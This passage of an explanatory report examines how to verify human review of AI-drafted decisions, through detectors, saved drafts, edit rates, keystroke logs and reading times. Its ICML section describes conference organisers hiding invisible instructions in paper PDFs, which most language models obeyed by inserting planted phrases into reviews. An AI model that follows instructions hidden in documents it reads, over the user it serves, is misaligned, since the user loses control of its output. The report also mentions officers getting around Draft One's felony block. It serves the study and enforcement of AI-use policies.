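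Counting in-between verdicts as AI also produces more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero rarely labelled these essays "AI", but false positives rose about tenfold when the study also counted "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts.

Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on a range of texts in which the ideas and the wording came from different sources:

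| Text | Share Pangram 4 flagged |
|---|---|
| Web documents from before ChatGPT | 0% |
| Documents that AI planned and wrote | 97% |
| Human essays after minor AI corrections | 55% |
| Human essays that AI rewrote, keeping the content | 94% |
| AI text written from a full human outline | 92% |
| Stories that people wrote from an AI outline | 8% |

A detector's flag could mean that AI planned and wrote everything, or that someone asked a chatbot to tidy up their grammar. Most tests of edited text also use human writing that AI has changed, whereas an official edits an AI draft. A saved copy of that draft would be much better evidence of what the official contributed.

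### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-drafted texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI drafts 200 of an office's 1,000 letters, the detector flags 180 of them and 8 of the 800 human letters, so about 96% of its flags are correct. If AI drafts only 20 of the 1,000, the detector flags 18 of them and about 10 of the 980 human letters, so only about 65% of its flags are correct. In both cases a flag multiplies the odds of AI drafting by 90 (the likelihood ratio), but the prior odds are 1 to 4 in the first case and 1 to 49 in the second.

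Better detectors have made this objection much weaker. A cautious reading of Desai and colleagues' results gives a detection rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.03%. At those rates, a flag would be right more than 98% of the time even in the second office, but only if the false positive rate is just as low for the type of document in dispute.

Estimating what share of an office's texts AI drafted is easier than identifying which ones. If the detector's error rates are known, the share is (share flagged − false positive rate)/(detection rate − false positive rate). In the second office the weaker detector flags 2.78% of letters, so the estimate is (2.78 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 2%. A manager would then know that AI had drafted about 20 letters in a thousand, but not which of the 28 flagged letters were among them.

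Visokay and colleagues used a version of this correction in which error rates varied by language, length and type of website. They estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Their estimated share was much lower on .gov sites than on .com sites.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

The largest tests of AI detection in a setting where people are supposed to exercise judgment have come from academic peer review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that AI fully generated 21% of the reviews submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. The developer of Pangram, a classifier that detects AI-generated text, produced the estimate by running Pangram on the reviews.

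If that classifier had the 0.3% false positive rate that Rajendhran and colleagues measured for Pangram 4, about one flagged review in 90 would be a false alarm. Errors on that scale would hardly change the overall estimate. But with thousands of reviews involved, they would matter a great deal if the conference punished people based on a flag alone.

ICLR let reviewers use AI, so the 21% was also not a count of rule-breaking. Reviewers had to disclose their use of AI and were responsible for its output. The organisers announced penalties for anyone who broke these rules or made false claims, and said they would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it. The 21% could have included both a reviewer who gave a chatbot a page of detailed criticisms and one who gave it only the paper.

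### The hidden instructions at ICML 2026

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had a clearer rule to enforce. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference split its reviewers between two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* adds that authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers only if they were willing to follow it as reviewers.

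The organisers looked for planted phrases instead of using a general AI detector. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper, so the chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion. Each PDF contained an instruction, invisible to a human reader, for any language model to include both phrases in the review. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

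The search turned up 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. People checked each one in case a reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. ICML deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were affected. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their designated reviewers had broken the rule. The organisers first linked these papers to all 506 reviewers, then corrected the figure to 398.

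They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001. An ordinary detector can't achieve so low an error rate because it looks for features that human writing sometimes shares, whereas an honest reviewer has no reason to use two arbitrary phrases chosen for that paper. But the method misses a lot of AI use. Models sometimes ignored the instruction, reviewers could remove or reword the phrases, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so the 795 reviews are best read as a minimum.

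A similar scheme at another AI conference, NeurIPS 2026, caused more argument. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, found the hidden text when he converted papers to Word. He thought one paper's authors had planted it to cheat and at first rejected the paper. Auer said that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, objected that the scheme would not fix peer review's bigger problems. Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML effort, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted-in reviews.

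The NeurIPS scheme may also produce weaker evidence. One of its phrases was "The claims of the paper", which many reviewers might write unprompted. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing. The organisers declined to discuss the details, so it is unclear how many matching phrases they required before acting.

### Court documents

Studies of AI drafting in the courts have focused on litigants' filings. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports a study in which the AI-text detector Pangram flagged 18% of the 2026 federal complaints it examined. Georgetown Law's response objects that the researchers relied on a single benchmark of Pangram's accuracy, which included no legal text.

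Later work by Stanford researchers suggests the objection was sound. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same set of Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, which gives a detector less evidence to use. The researchers built a new benchmark from filings with invented citations, where AI use was beyond serious doubt, and calibrated their detectors against it. Using those detectors, they found that the share of the Santa Clara complaints they examined that showed signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026.

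*The New Pro Se* (2026) uses a simpler method to flag federal complaints, combining how even the sentence lengths are, how often words typical of AI writing appear, and how varied the vocabulary is. It finds a net rise of 9.8% in flagged complaints since AI tools arrived. It treats the measure as a proxy for AI-style drafting that cannot prove AI use in any one complaint.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for judges' opinions or other official decisions. The nearest evidence is judges' own reports. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that only 1.8% of the 112 federal judges surveyed, or two judges, said they used AI to draft documents that courts file, such as orders and opinions. Some others may have preferred not to say. If the true share is anywhere near that low, a flag on an opinion would be as doubtful as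 one on a letter from an office that seldom uses AI.

### Who wrote the words and who did the thinking

Lawyers have already begun to use AI detectors against each other. *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* (Koebler, 2026) reports that US government lawyers cite Pangram results in court. According to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), the government lawyers told a Texas court that their opponents were conducting a "defense by ChatGPT". Some of the defence filings had already disclosed that AI helped prepare them. For those filings, Pangram could at best confirm the disclosure, and its results could not show the court whether the defence lawyers had checked the arguments.

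A detector is most useful when someone claims to have written a text unaided. It could help to enforce Quebec's ban on AI-drafted judicial reasons or expose an official who falsely denies using a chatbot. Kémy Adé's refusal letter, however, stated that AI had assisted the review. If a department uses AI to draft all its refusals, a good detector will flag nearly every letter whether the officer studied the file or ignored it, so a flag has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of real review.

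Detection can also count against people who did all the thinking themselves. A judge might decide every point in a case and then give an AI system a full outline to write up. Pangram 4 flagged the great majority of the texts that Rajendhran and colleagues produced in roughly this way. Their own detector, IdeaLens, flagged only 7% of them. It reduces a document to an outline of its claims and their order, discarding most of the wording, and judges whether the ideas look like a person's or an AI's, which is closer to what a checker wants to know.

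But a person can adopt someone else's ideas after testing them thoroughly. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal* that Pangram rated as entirely AI-generated, and he replied that of course he had used AI. His editor said nobody could doubt that it was his genuine opinion. IdeaLens classed the ideas as AI-generated too, though Rajendhran and colleagues caution that this is not direct evidence of how he wrote the piece. Even if the classification was correct, Druckenmiller could have examined every claim before publishing the piece.

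The opposite mistake, missing an AI's role because a person wrote the words, is just as easy to make. Pangram seldom flagged stories people wrote from an AI's outline. An officer who accepted an AI system's reasons for a refusal without opening the file, and then reworded them, could well pass as the refusal's unaided author.

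## Comparing the AI draft with the signed version

Anyone with a saved copy of the AI's draft can compare it with the signed document and see which words changed. The record of how a draft changed before signing is called an edit trace. It may range from just the two versions to a log of every keystroke. Some organisations keep no edit trace, so a checker should first find out whether the draft still exists.

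### Draft One and the missing drafts

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's camera into a written report. The officer reviews the draft, fills in bracketed gaps and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it. They then submit the report or paste it into the department's records system.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals, and found that the software kept neither the first draft nor any later version. Once an officer had pasted the text elsewhere and closed the browser tab, the draft was gone. An Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices.

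Another Axon executive argued that an officer using a word processor wouldn't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a word processor's drafts all come from one author, while a Draft One report has two authors. EFF has the better argument for someone checking human review, because an officer who typed a report from scratch must at least have composed it, even if the earlier drafts are gone. With Draft One, the deleted draft was the only record of what the officer had contributed.

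Draft One kept a log showing that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. Both entries would appear whether or not the officer had read the text. Some departments could not list their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one".

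Axon could learn more than its customers about how officers edit AI drafts. Axon's *FAQ* describes a programme in which a language model compares participating departments' drafts with the reports officers submitted. Axon keeps summaries of the edits, with personal details removed. From these the company could learn what officers tend to add, such as lists of physical evidence, but they would not help a defence lawyer find out what one officer changed in a particular report.

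Since January 2026, California's SB 524 has required police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the report itself. AGORA's *California SB 524*, an unofficial copy of the law, defines that draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The department must also keep an audit trail identifying who used the AI and which recordings it worked from. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and two police associations opposed it. In *SB 524* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that officers who trusted the technology too much might review its drafts less critically.

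The signature adds little, since Draft One already collected the officer's signature. The draft and the recordings are much more useful because together they let an auditor establish whether the draft was wrong and whether the officer corrected it.

When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply as it stood. Departments would have to save the drafts themselves, persuade Axon to change the product, or stop using it. Axon changed the product, and the May revision of its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a retention feature planned for December 2025 and available only to US police. The feature is off by default, so Californian departments have to turn it on. Axon says this default avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies.

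Some police departments may have no legal duty to keep the AI draft. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) reports that in August 2026, police in three Wyoming cities were testing AI for writing reports and examining evidence. No Wyoming law specifically required them to keep the original draft or to disclose in the finished report that AI had helped write it.

A department that turns on draft retention can still lose drafts. One optional setting deletes a draft along with the recordings it was based on, and Axon advises against this setting where a department must keep reports longer than footage. If a department seals part of a case and redacts the narrative, the software deletes the entire original draft, so anyone who wants a copy must download it first.

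### What a saved draft leaves out

Axon saves the untouched draft but not the versions the officer creates while editing, so comparing the draft with the signed report shows only the net change. If an officer deleted a sentence about a threat, played the recording again and put the sentence back, the two versions of that sentence would match even though the officer had checked the point. The comparison also doesn't show who prompted a change. A supervisor may have sent the report back with corrections for the officer to type in.

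The draft may also contain the officer's own account. Before Draft One writes anything, an officer can dictate or type details for it to include, and some departments let officers generate a report this way without any recording. Axon doesn't keep these details, though the log shows that the officer provided some. An officer who dictates a full account and leaves the draft unchanged because it reflects that account accurately would have an edit rate of zero, as would an officer who provides no details and submits the draft unchanged. The log would distinguish them, but nobody could tell how much the first officer had supplied. The first officer's draft also fits awkwardly with California's definition, because AI did not produce it alone.

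The log also records the incident details an officer enters with each request, and these entries are more revealing. By default, Draft One does not write reports about felonies or arrests, and a supervisor can see from the log whether an officer was blocked, changed the details and tried again. The officer might have been correcting a mistake, but a pattern of such entries would suggest they were getting around the safeguard.

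The department's settings can also show what the officer was able to check. When an administrator creates a new type of user account, Axon's software by default lets those users read transcripts and generate drafts but not play the video or audio. Unless the administrator changes this, an officer with such an account can compare the draft only with their memory and a software-generated transcript.

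### Requiring officers to change the draft

A department can set Draft One to require officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the draft's words. It can block reports that fall short, or show a warning and let the officer submit anyway. Axon presents the requirement as a way to ensure that officers read and revise what the software writes. Deleting words, moving them and typing new text into a bracketed gap all count as changes. Removing the absurd errors that some departments have the software insert doesn't count.

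Requiring officers to change a minimum percentage of each AI draft makes their edits less informative. Without this requirement, an officer who has changed 12% of a report has probably found something that needed changing. If the minimum is 10%, an officer who hasn't read the report can comply by moving a 40-word paragraph in a 400-word draft. An officer who has carefully checked an accurate draft must make pointless changes, any of which could introduce an error. If nearly all of a department's reports differ from their drafts by just over 10%, a checker can learn little from those differences about how carefully officers reviewed the drafts.

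The rule may still help, because changing words at least requires an officer to open the text and work in it. But a department that wants to use edits as evidence would do better with the warning, which lets an officer submit an accurate draft unchanged.

### Counting changed words

Hospitals have published more detailed figures than police departments. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to edit and sign. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes, and the company that supplied it measured how much of each draft survived:

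share retained = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the final note)

An edit is a word that the doctor added, deleted or replaced. The share changed is the number of edits divided by the length of the final note.

The percentage of words changed in a draft doesn't show whether the reviewer corrected an important error. Suppose a 400-word note gives a drug dose as 50 mg when the doctor prescribed 5 mg. Correcting the number changes one word, or 0.25% of the note. Another doctor who replaces 40 words with synonyms but leaves the wrong dose in place changes 10%. The same problem arises in police reports. SmarterArticles contrasts a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband with one who reached "into" it, a one-word difference that could help to justify a shooting. A rule requiring officers to change at least 10% of the draft would block an officer who corrected only that word, but accept a 400-word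 report with 40 cosmetic changes and the wrong word still in it.

The formula also treats cutting and adding differently. If a doctor cuts a 400-word draft to 200 words, that counts as 200 edits to a 200-word note, so the share retained is zero even though the AI wrote every remaining word. If the doctor instead adds 200 words to the draft, that counts as 200 edits to a 600-word note, and the share retained is 67%.

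Another measure counts the words that the draft and the reply have in common but ignores their order. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) used it in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital, where the software offered a choice between an AI draft and a blank page. By this measure, "Stop aspirin and start warfarin" would be a perfect match for "stop warfarin and start aspirin".

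They also reported a percentage of "words adjusted", which is the difference in length between the draft and the reply, divided by the length of the draft. A doctor who replaced every word without changing the length would score zero. Replies that clinicians wrote from scratch had a median score of 46%, which a reader could easily take to mean that about half of the AI's words remained. Before comparing edit rates from two organisations, a checker needs to know how each calculated them.

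The record of whether clinicians chose to start from the draft may be more useful than either measure. They did so in 58% of replies, and in 43% of those they kept a substantial part of it (at least a 10% match), so only about a quarter of all replies relied much on the AI's wording. The drafts came from GPT-4, a model from 2023, so many may have been poor. Even so, where reviewers often reject drafts, accepting one looks more like a choice. Ear, nose and throat doctors started from the draft 93% of the time, while gastroenterologists did so 30% of the time.

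### Why an unedited note proves little

At UC Davis, the supplier could provide note-by-note figures for only 960 of the notes. Doctors changed a median of 9.0% of a note and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual doctors.

The doctors also rated 356 of the AI's drafts for errors. They had no concerns about 68%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. Omissions were the most common problem, affecting 18% of drafts.

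If 68% of drafts need no correction, a careful doctor who changes only what is wrong will leave about 68% of them unedited, while a doctor who signs without reading will leave them all unedited. An unedited note is therefore about 0.68 times as likely to come from the careful doctor as from the one who doesn't read, and a checker who began at even odds would still put the probability of careful review at about 40%.

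Real doctors also edit drafts for reasons other than fixing errors, which makes an unedited note more suspicious. The UC Davis doctors left far fewer than 68% of drafts alone, so they probably changed many that contained no errors. An unedited note is unusual and deserves an explanation if the doctor usually rewrites a third of every draft, but not if the doctor changes only errors. A checker should therefore compare a disputed note with the signer's other notes before comparing it with a hospital average.

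Even then, a low average is ambiguous. The doctor who changed 1.9% of words may have trusted the tool too much, or may have had straightforward cases and dictated clearly. The share changed also varied by medical specialty, with a median of 34.4% in ear, nose and throat notes and 8.3% in family practice, though the first figure comes from only 21 notes.

The edit figures and the error ratings come from different samples, so nobody can tell how many of the 143 unedited notes had errors like those in the 19 dangerous drafts. At the error rate of the rated drafts, about eight would have contained a potentially serious error. If doctors left the notes alone because they had read them and found nothing wrong, the number could be close to zero. The doctors were also rating drafts of their own notes, so the 68% may include some errors that they missed.

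Human review can remove errors. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in dentistry and other healthcare, cites research in which human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The researchers could compare the errors in the notes before and after review, which is more informative than counting changed words.

### What clinicians change and why

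A checker learns more from reading the edits than from counting them. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, used software to align AI drafts word by word with finished notes from another hospital system, the University of California, Irvine. In 200 notes that clinicians had edited, they found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which they grouped into 713 passages. Eight researchers then classified what had changed in each passage.

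Most of the changes concerned clinical facts. Clinicians changed details of tests, procedures or other orders in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. (A passage could fall into several categories.) In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to "500 mg". Clinicians changed terminology in 11.6% of passages and style in 7.2%, so the 40 synonyms in the worked example are not typical of these clinicians' edits.

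However, the style category covered only politeness and expressions of certainty, so it would have missed some cosmetic rewording. It also included changing "due to" to "likely due to", which changes the meaning of a diagnosis in the note. Even after training, the eight researchers agreed only moderately well on how to classify passages.

A change to a clinical fact doesn't always correct an error, either. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians about why they edited drafts. Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, and one described a draft that had given the patient a spouse's transplant history. But 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to read. Some added detail to justify a visit's billing level. One had learned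 to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have lupus.

An added "likely" could therefore reflect real doubt about this patient or a habit the doctor applies to every diagnosis. To tell which, a checker could see whether the doctor makes the same change in every note. A change that fits only this case, such as deleting the mention of the spouse's transplant, is much harder to make without reading the draft.

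At the error rates given at the start of this report, a careful reviewer corrects a material mistake in 4% of files. If someone who barely reads the drafts corrects one in 0.2%, a single such correction multiplies the odds that the review was careful by 20. Cosmetic changes are much weaker evidence. If careful reviewers polish the wording in 70% of files and careless ones in 50%, polished wording multiplies the odds by only 1.4. A corrected dose shows that the doctor read the line about medication, but not necessarily the rest of the note.

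An addition can be strong evidence of independent judgment if the information was unavailable to the AI. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, compared drafts, final notes and consultation transcripts for 248 patients at a Melbourne hospital. Doctors added 18,140 words and deleted only 2,274. In the typical note they added 50 words and deleted none. Of the 872 separate additions, 722 contained information already in the transcript, so the doctors were mostly restoring what the AI had left out. The other 150 must have come from somewhere else, such as a physical examination, the patient's records or the doctor's own reasoning. These 150 included 45 of the 193 additions to treatment plans.

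Omissions are hard to spot, but the Melbourne doctors had been in the room and could notice when the draft left out something the patient had told them. The California committee heard that an AI system had described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. Anyone who remembered the conversation could have corrected that, but a person who saw only the note would have had no reason to doubt it. An immigration officer lacks the doctors' advantage because the officer wasn't present for the events in the file. High correction rates in hospitals therefore don't show that officials who sign AI-drafted refusals correct drafts as effectively.

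### Estimating a catch rate from saved drafts

If an organisation keeps its AI drafts and the material behind them, an auditor can directly estimate how often reviewers catch errors in real cases, which is more useful than counting edits. The auditor checks a sample of drafts against the recordings and calculates what share of the errors reviewers corrected in the signed reports. SB 524 makes this possible for Californian police, as long as the department still has the footage.

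The method takes a lot of work. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, an auditor has to check about 190 drafts to find ten. If officers corrected eight of the ten, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%. That may be enough to show that a department's review is more than a formality, but an auditor can't learn much from it about an individual officer, who may have signed only a few of the faulty drafts. The estimate is also probably too high, because the auditor may miss the same subtle errors the officer missed.

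Researchers can still assess the finished reports when no drafts were saved. SmarterArticles describes a May 2026 study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, in which 92 experienced police supervisors rated 80 reports without knowing that officers had used Draft One for 20 of them. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate, by about the difference between the 50th and 36th percentiles, but did no better than chance at identifying which reports AI had helped write. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, likewise conclude from research on these tools that AI can introduce errors even when officers review the reports.

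Adams's results suggest that officers' editing did not bring the drafts up to the standard of reports written without AI, though 20 reports is a small sample. An auditor could not tell from ratings of the finished reports how much the officers had corrected. The officers might have fixed most of the errors in poor drafts, or left nearly all the errors in better ones. The auditor would need the original drafts to know.

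### Keystroke logs and writing replays

A keystroke log records each key a person pressed and when, and replay software uses the log to play back how a document developed. A replay can show some changes that comparing two saved versions would miss. It would show the officer deleting the sentence about a threat and later restoring it. It could also show that a minimum-change rule blocked an officer's submission and that the officer then rearranged words until the report went through.

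Keystroke timing can also help distinguish composing from copying. People tend to slow down when composing more complex content but keep a steadier pace when copying. In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026), who works for Writerslogic, a company in this field, found that the correlation between text complexity and the gaps between keystrokes was 0.35 to 0.55 for people composing and below 0.15 for people copying. On data from 4,971 writers, a simple classifier achieved an AUC of 0.83, meaning that, given one composed and one copied text, it would rank them correctly about 83% of the time. That error rate might be acceptable for choosing which files to examine, but not for disciplining someone.

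How much a reviewer writes is also a poor measure of how carefully they reviewed the draft. An officer who checks every fact in a refusal and finds nothing to change leaves an almost empty log, as does one who signs without reading. The log is more useful when a reviewer adds reasons, because it can support the claim that they composed that passage. It still can't show whether they were only rewording an AI's reasons.

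Collecting these records reduces staff privacy. According to *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), typing patterns can identify individuals and reveal signs of fatigue or neurological disease. The paper cites research in which software inferred which of 15 emotional states people were in with 77–88% accuracy. An employer that logged keystrokes to prove that its staff review AI drafts would therefore also collect sensitive data about their health and mood.

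The paper proposes a cryptographic proof that a person composed a text. The proof would not reveal the typing data or identify the person, so a department defending a particular officer's decision would need other evidence, such as login records, that the officer did the typing.

People can also fake typing records, as *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) shows. A log from the reviewer's own computer is therefore weak evidence if the reviewer had a motive to deceive. An original draft that the vendor's system saved automatically is harder to tamper with, provided the reviewer cannot alter or delete it.

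## Reading time, workload and approval rates

An organisation that keeps no drafts usually still has records of how many decisions each person signed, and when. These records can show that a reviewer had too little time to do what the organisation claims, but not that a reviewer with enough time used it well.

### How much reading fits into a day

Adults read ordinary prose at about 240 words a minute. At that speed a 400-word draft takes 100 seconds, before the reviewer opens any supporting documents. Suppose an officer works for 7.5 hours, or 450 minutes, and signs 120 refusals of that length. Reading the drafts alone takes 200 minutes, which leaves 250 for the applicants' files. If each file runs to 9,000 words, about 30 pages, that is enough time to read six of the 120. An officer who reads twice as fast could read 18.

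The department therefore can't truthfully say that the officer read every file that day. The calculation even overstates how many files the officer could have read, since it allows no time for thinking or typing. But it only limits the total for the day, not the time spent on any one case, so the disputed file may have been one of the six. The chance of that is 5%, unless something about the file would have caught the officer's attention.

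The limit also depends on what the organisation says its reviewers do. After reading the draft, the same officer had an average of 125 seconds left per case, enough to look up a fact or two, such as the job duties in Kémy Adé's application. If 300 of the 400 words are standard paragraphs, an experienced officer needs only 25 seconds to read the rest. A checker should work out the shortest time in which a competent person could do what the organisation claims, and treat the claim as refuted only if the recorded times are shorter.

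### What the logs record

Document systems commonly log when an account opened a file and when it signed. Some web-based tools also record scrolling and whether the document's window was in front. Log entries for source documents are often the most useful. An officer who never opened the application and had no other copy can't have compared the draft with it, however long the draft was on the screen.

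Logs can overstate how long an officer spent reading. If an officer opens a refusal before lunch and signs it afterwards, the log shows an hour. Scrolling to the end isn't good evidence of reading either, because it takes a second or two and people do it to reach the signature button. Logs can also understate a review, because the officer may have read a printout or discussed the case with a colleague the day before. A checker should ask about this before relying on a short time.

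A short reading time is much stronger evidence against real review than a long one is for it, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the file stays open for at least 100 seconds in 95% of real reviews and, because people get interrupted, in 40% of sham ones. A time that long multiplies the odds of real review by only about 2.4. Suppose also that the file is open for less than five seconds in 0.1% of real reviews and 30% of sham ones. A time that short divides the odds by 300.

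A long viewing time is even weaker evidence once staff know they are being timed, since anyone can leave a window open. If the software disables the signature button for the first 100 seconds, every review lasts at least that long, so a checker learns nothing from the minimum review time.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute over reviewers' time concerns Cigna, a large American health insurer. Its PxDx system ("procedure to diagnosis") checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment medically necessary. The system pays matching claims automatically and sends mismatches to the company's doctors, called medical directors, to sign off as denials. PxDx doesn't draft reasoning as a language model does, but Cigna makes the usual defense that a qualified person made the decision.

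In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through the PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

ProPublica later attributed the 1.2-second average to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Neither report explains how the time per claim was measured. At that average, a batch of 50 takes one minute, so a doctor might have glanced down the list before signing, or looked at two or three claims and signed off on the rest without looking.

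Because the spreadsheets also counted each doctor's claims, a checker can calculate an upper limit on the time per claim without relying on that average. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Working twelve hours every day, including weekends, would have given her 21 seconds. The limit depends on the counts being right, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them.

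Cigna allowed far more time for other decisions. According to a later ProPublica story, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization (approval before treatment). Some medical directors complained that they could not do a good job in that time. At four minutes each, the 300,000 PxDx denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months, instead of the 100 hours they took at 1.2 seconds each.

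Prior authorizations are usually for more expensive care, so four minutes may be too high a standard for a routine blood test. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that reviewing them manually would require hiring many more medical directors.

Cigna replied publicly that PxDx is simple sorting technology without algorithms or AI. The company said it used the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients had already received them, and paid 94% of the claims automatically. Doctors' offices could resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna also sent ProPublica four complaints about the story but did not dispute the 1.2-second figure in any of them.

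In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their cases, Cigna called the figure inaccurate but gave no figure of its own. It said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

Confirming a mismatch between two codes takes very little time, which is Cigna's best argument, but software can do it without a doctor. If the doctor's role was to judge whether a particular patient needed the test, a few seconds without the patient's records was not enough.

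The short times don't show that the denials were wrong, and a longer review would not necessarily have been better. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no previously documented deficiency, though documenting one would have required a test. This doctor's letter referred to the records, so the doctor probably did more than click. An outside reviewer then examined van Terheyden's medical record and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

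Inspecting files one at a time can miss rushed reviews, because a denial signed in a second can look regular on its own. The problem appears only when someone counts how many denials the same doctor signed. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Report of CIGNA Health Management, Inc* (2022) describes an examination of 182 of the company's review files from late 2020. The examiners found missed deadlines and faulty letters, recommended moving a paragraph in one type of PxDx letter, and fined the company $8,500. Their findings don't include how long any reviewer took.

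### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that Cigna could not read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that, as alleged, doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

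At that stage the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that the 1.2-second figure is correct. He dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and broken a California law that allows only qualified clinicians to make such denials.

Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that the company had no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but had no evidence to contradict the officer. Someone who suspects that AI drafted a decision may likewise have to prove which process produced it before anyone will examine the quality of the review.

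In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second allegation. The case has since moved slowly. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) left two named plaintiffs.

According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in late August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed deadlines of 29 October for the plaintiffs to request class-action status and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and lawyers in the two cases are sharing witness interviews. At the time of the filing, no trial had tested how long the doctors really spent.

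### What a 99% approval rate could mean

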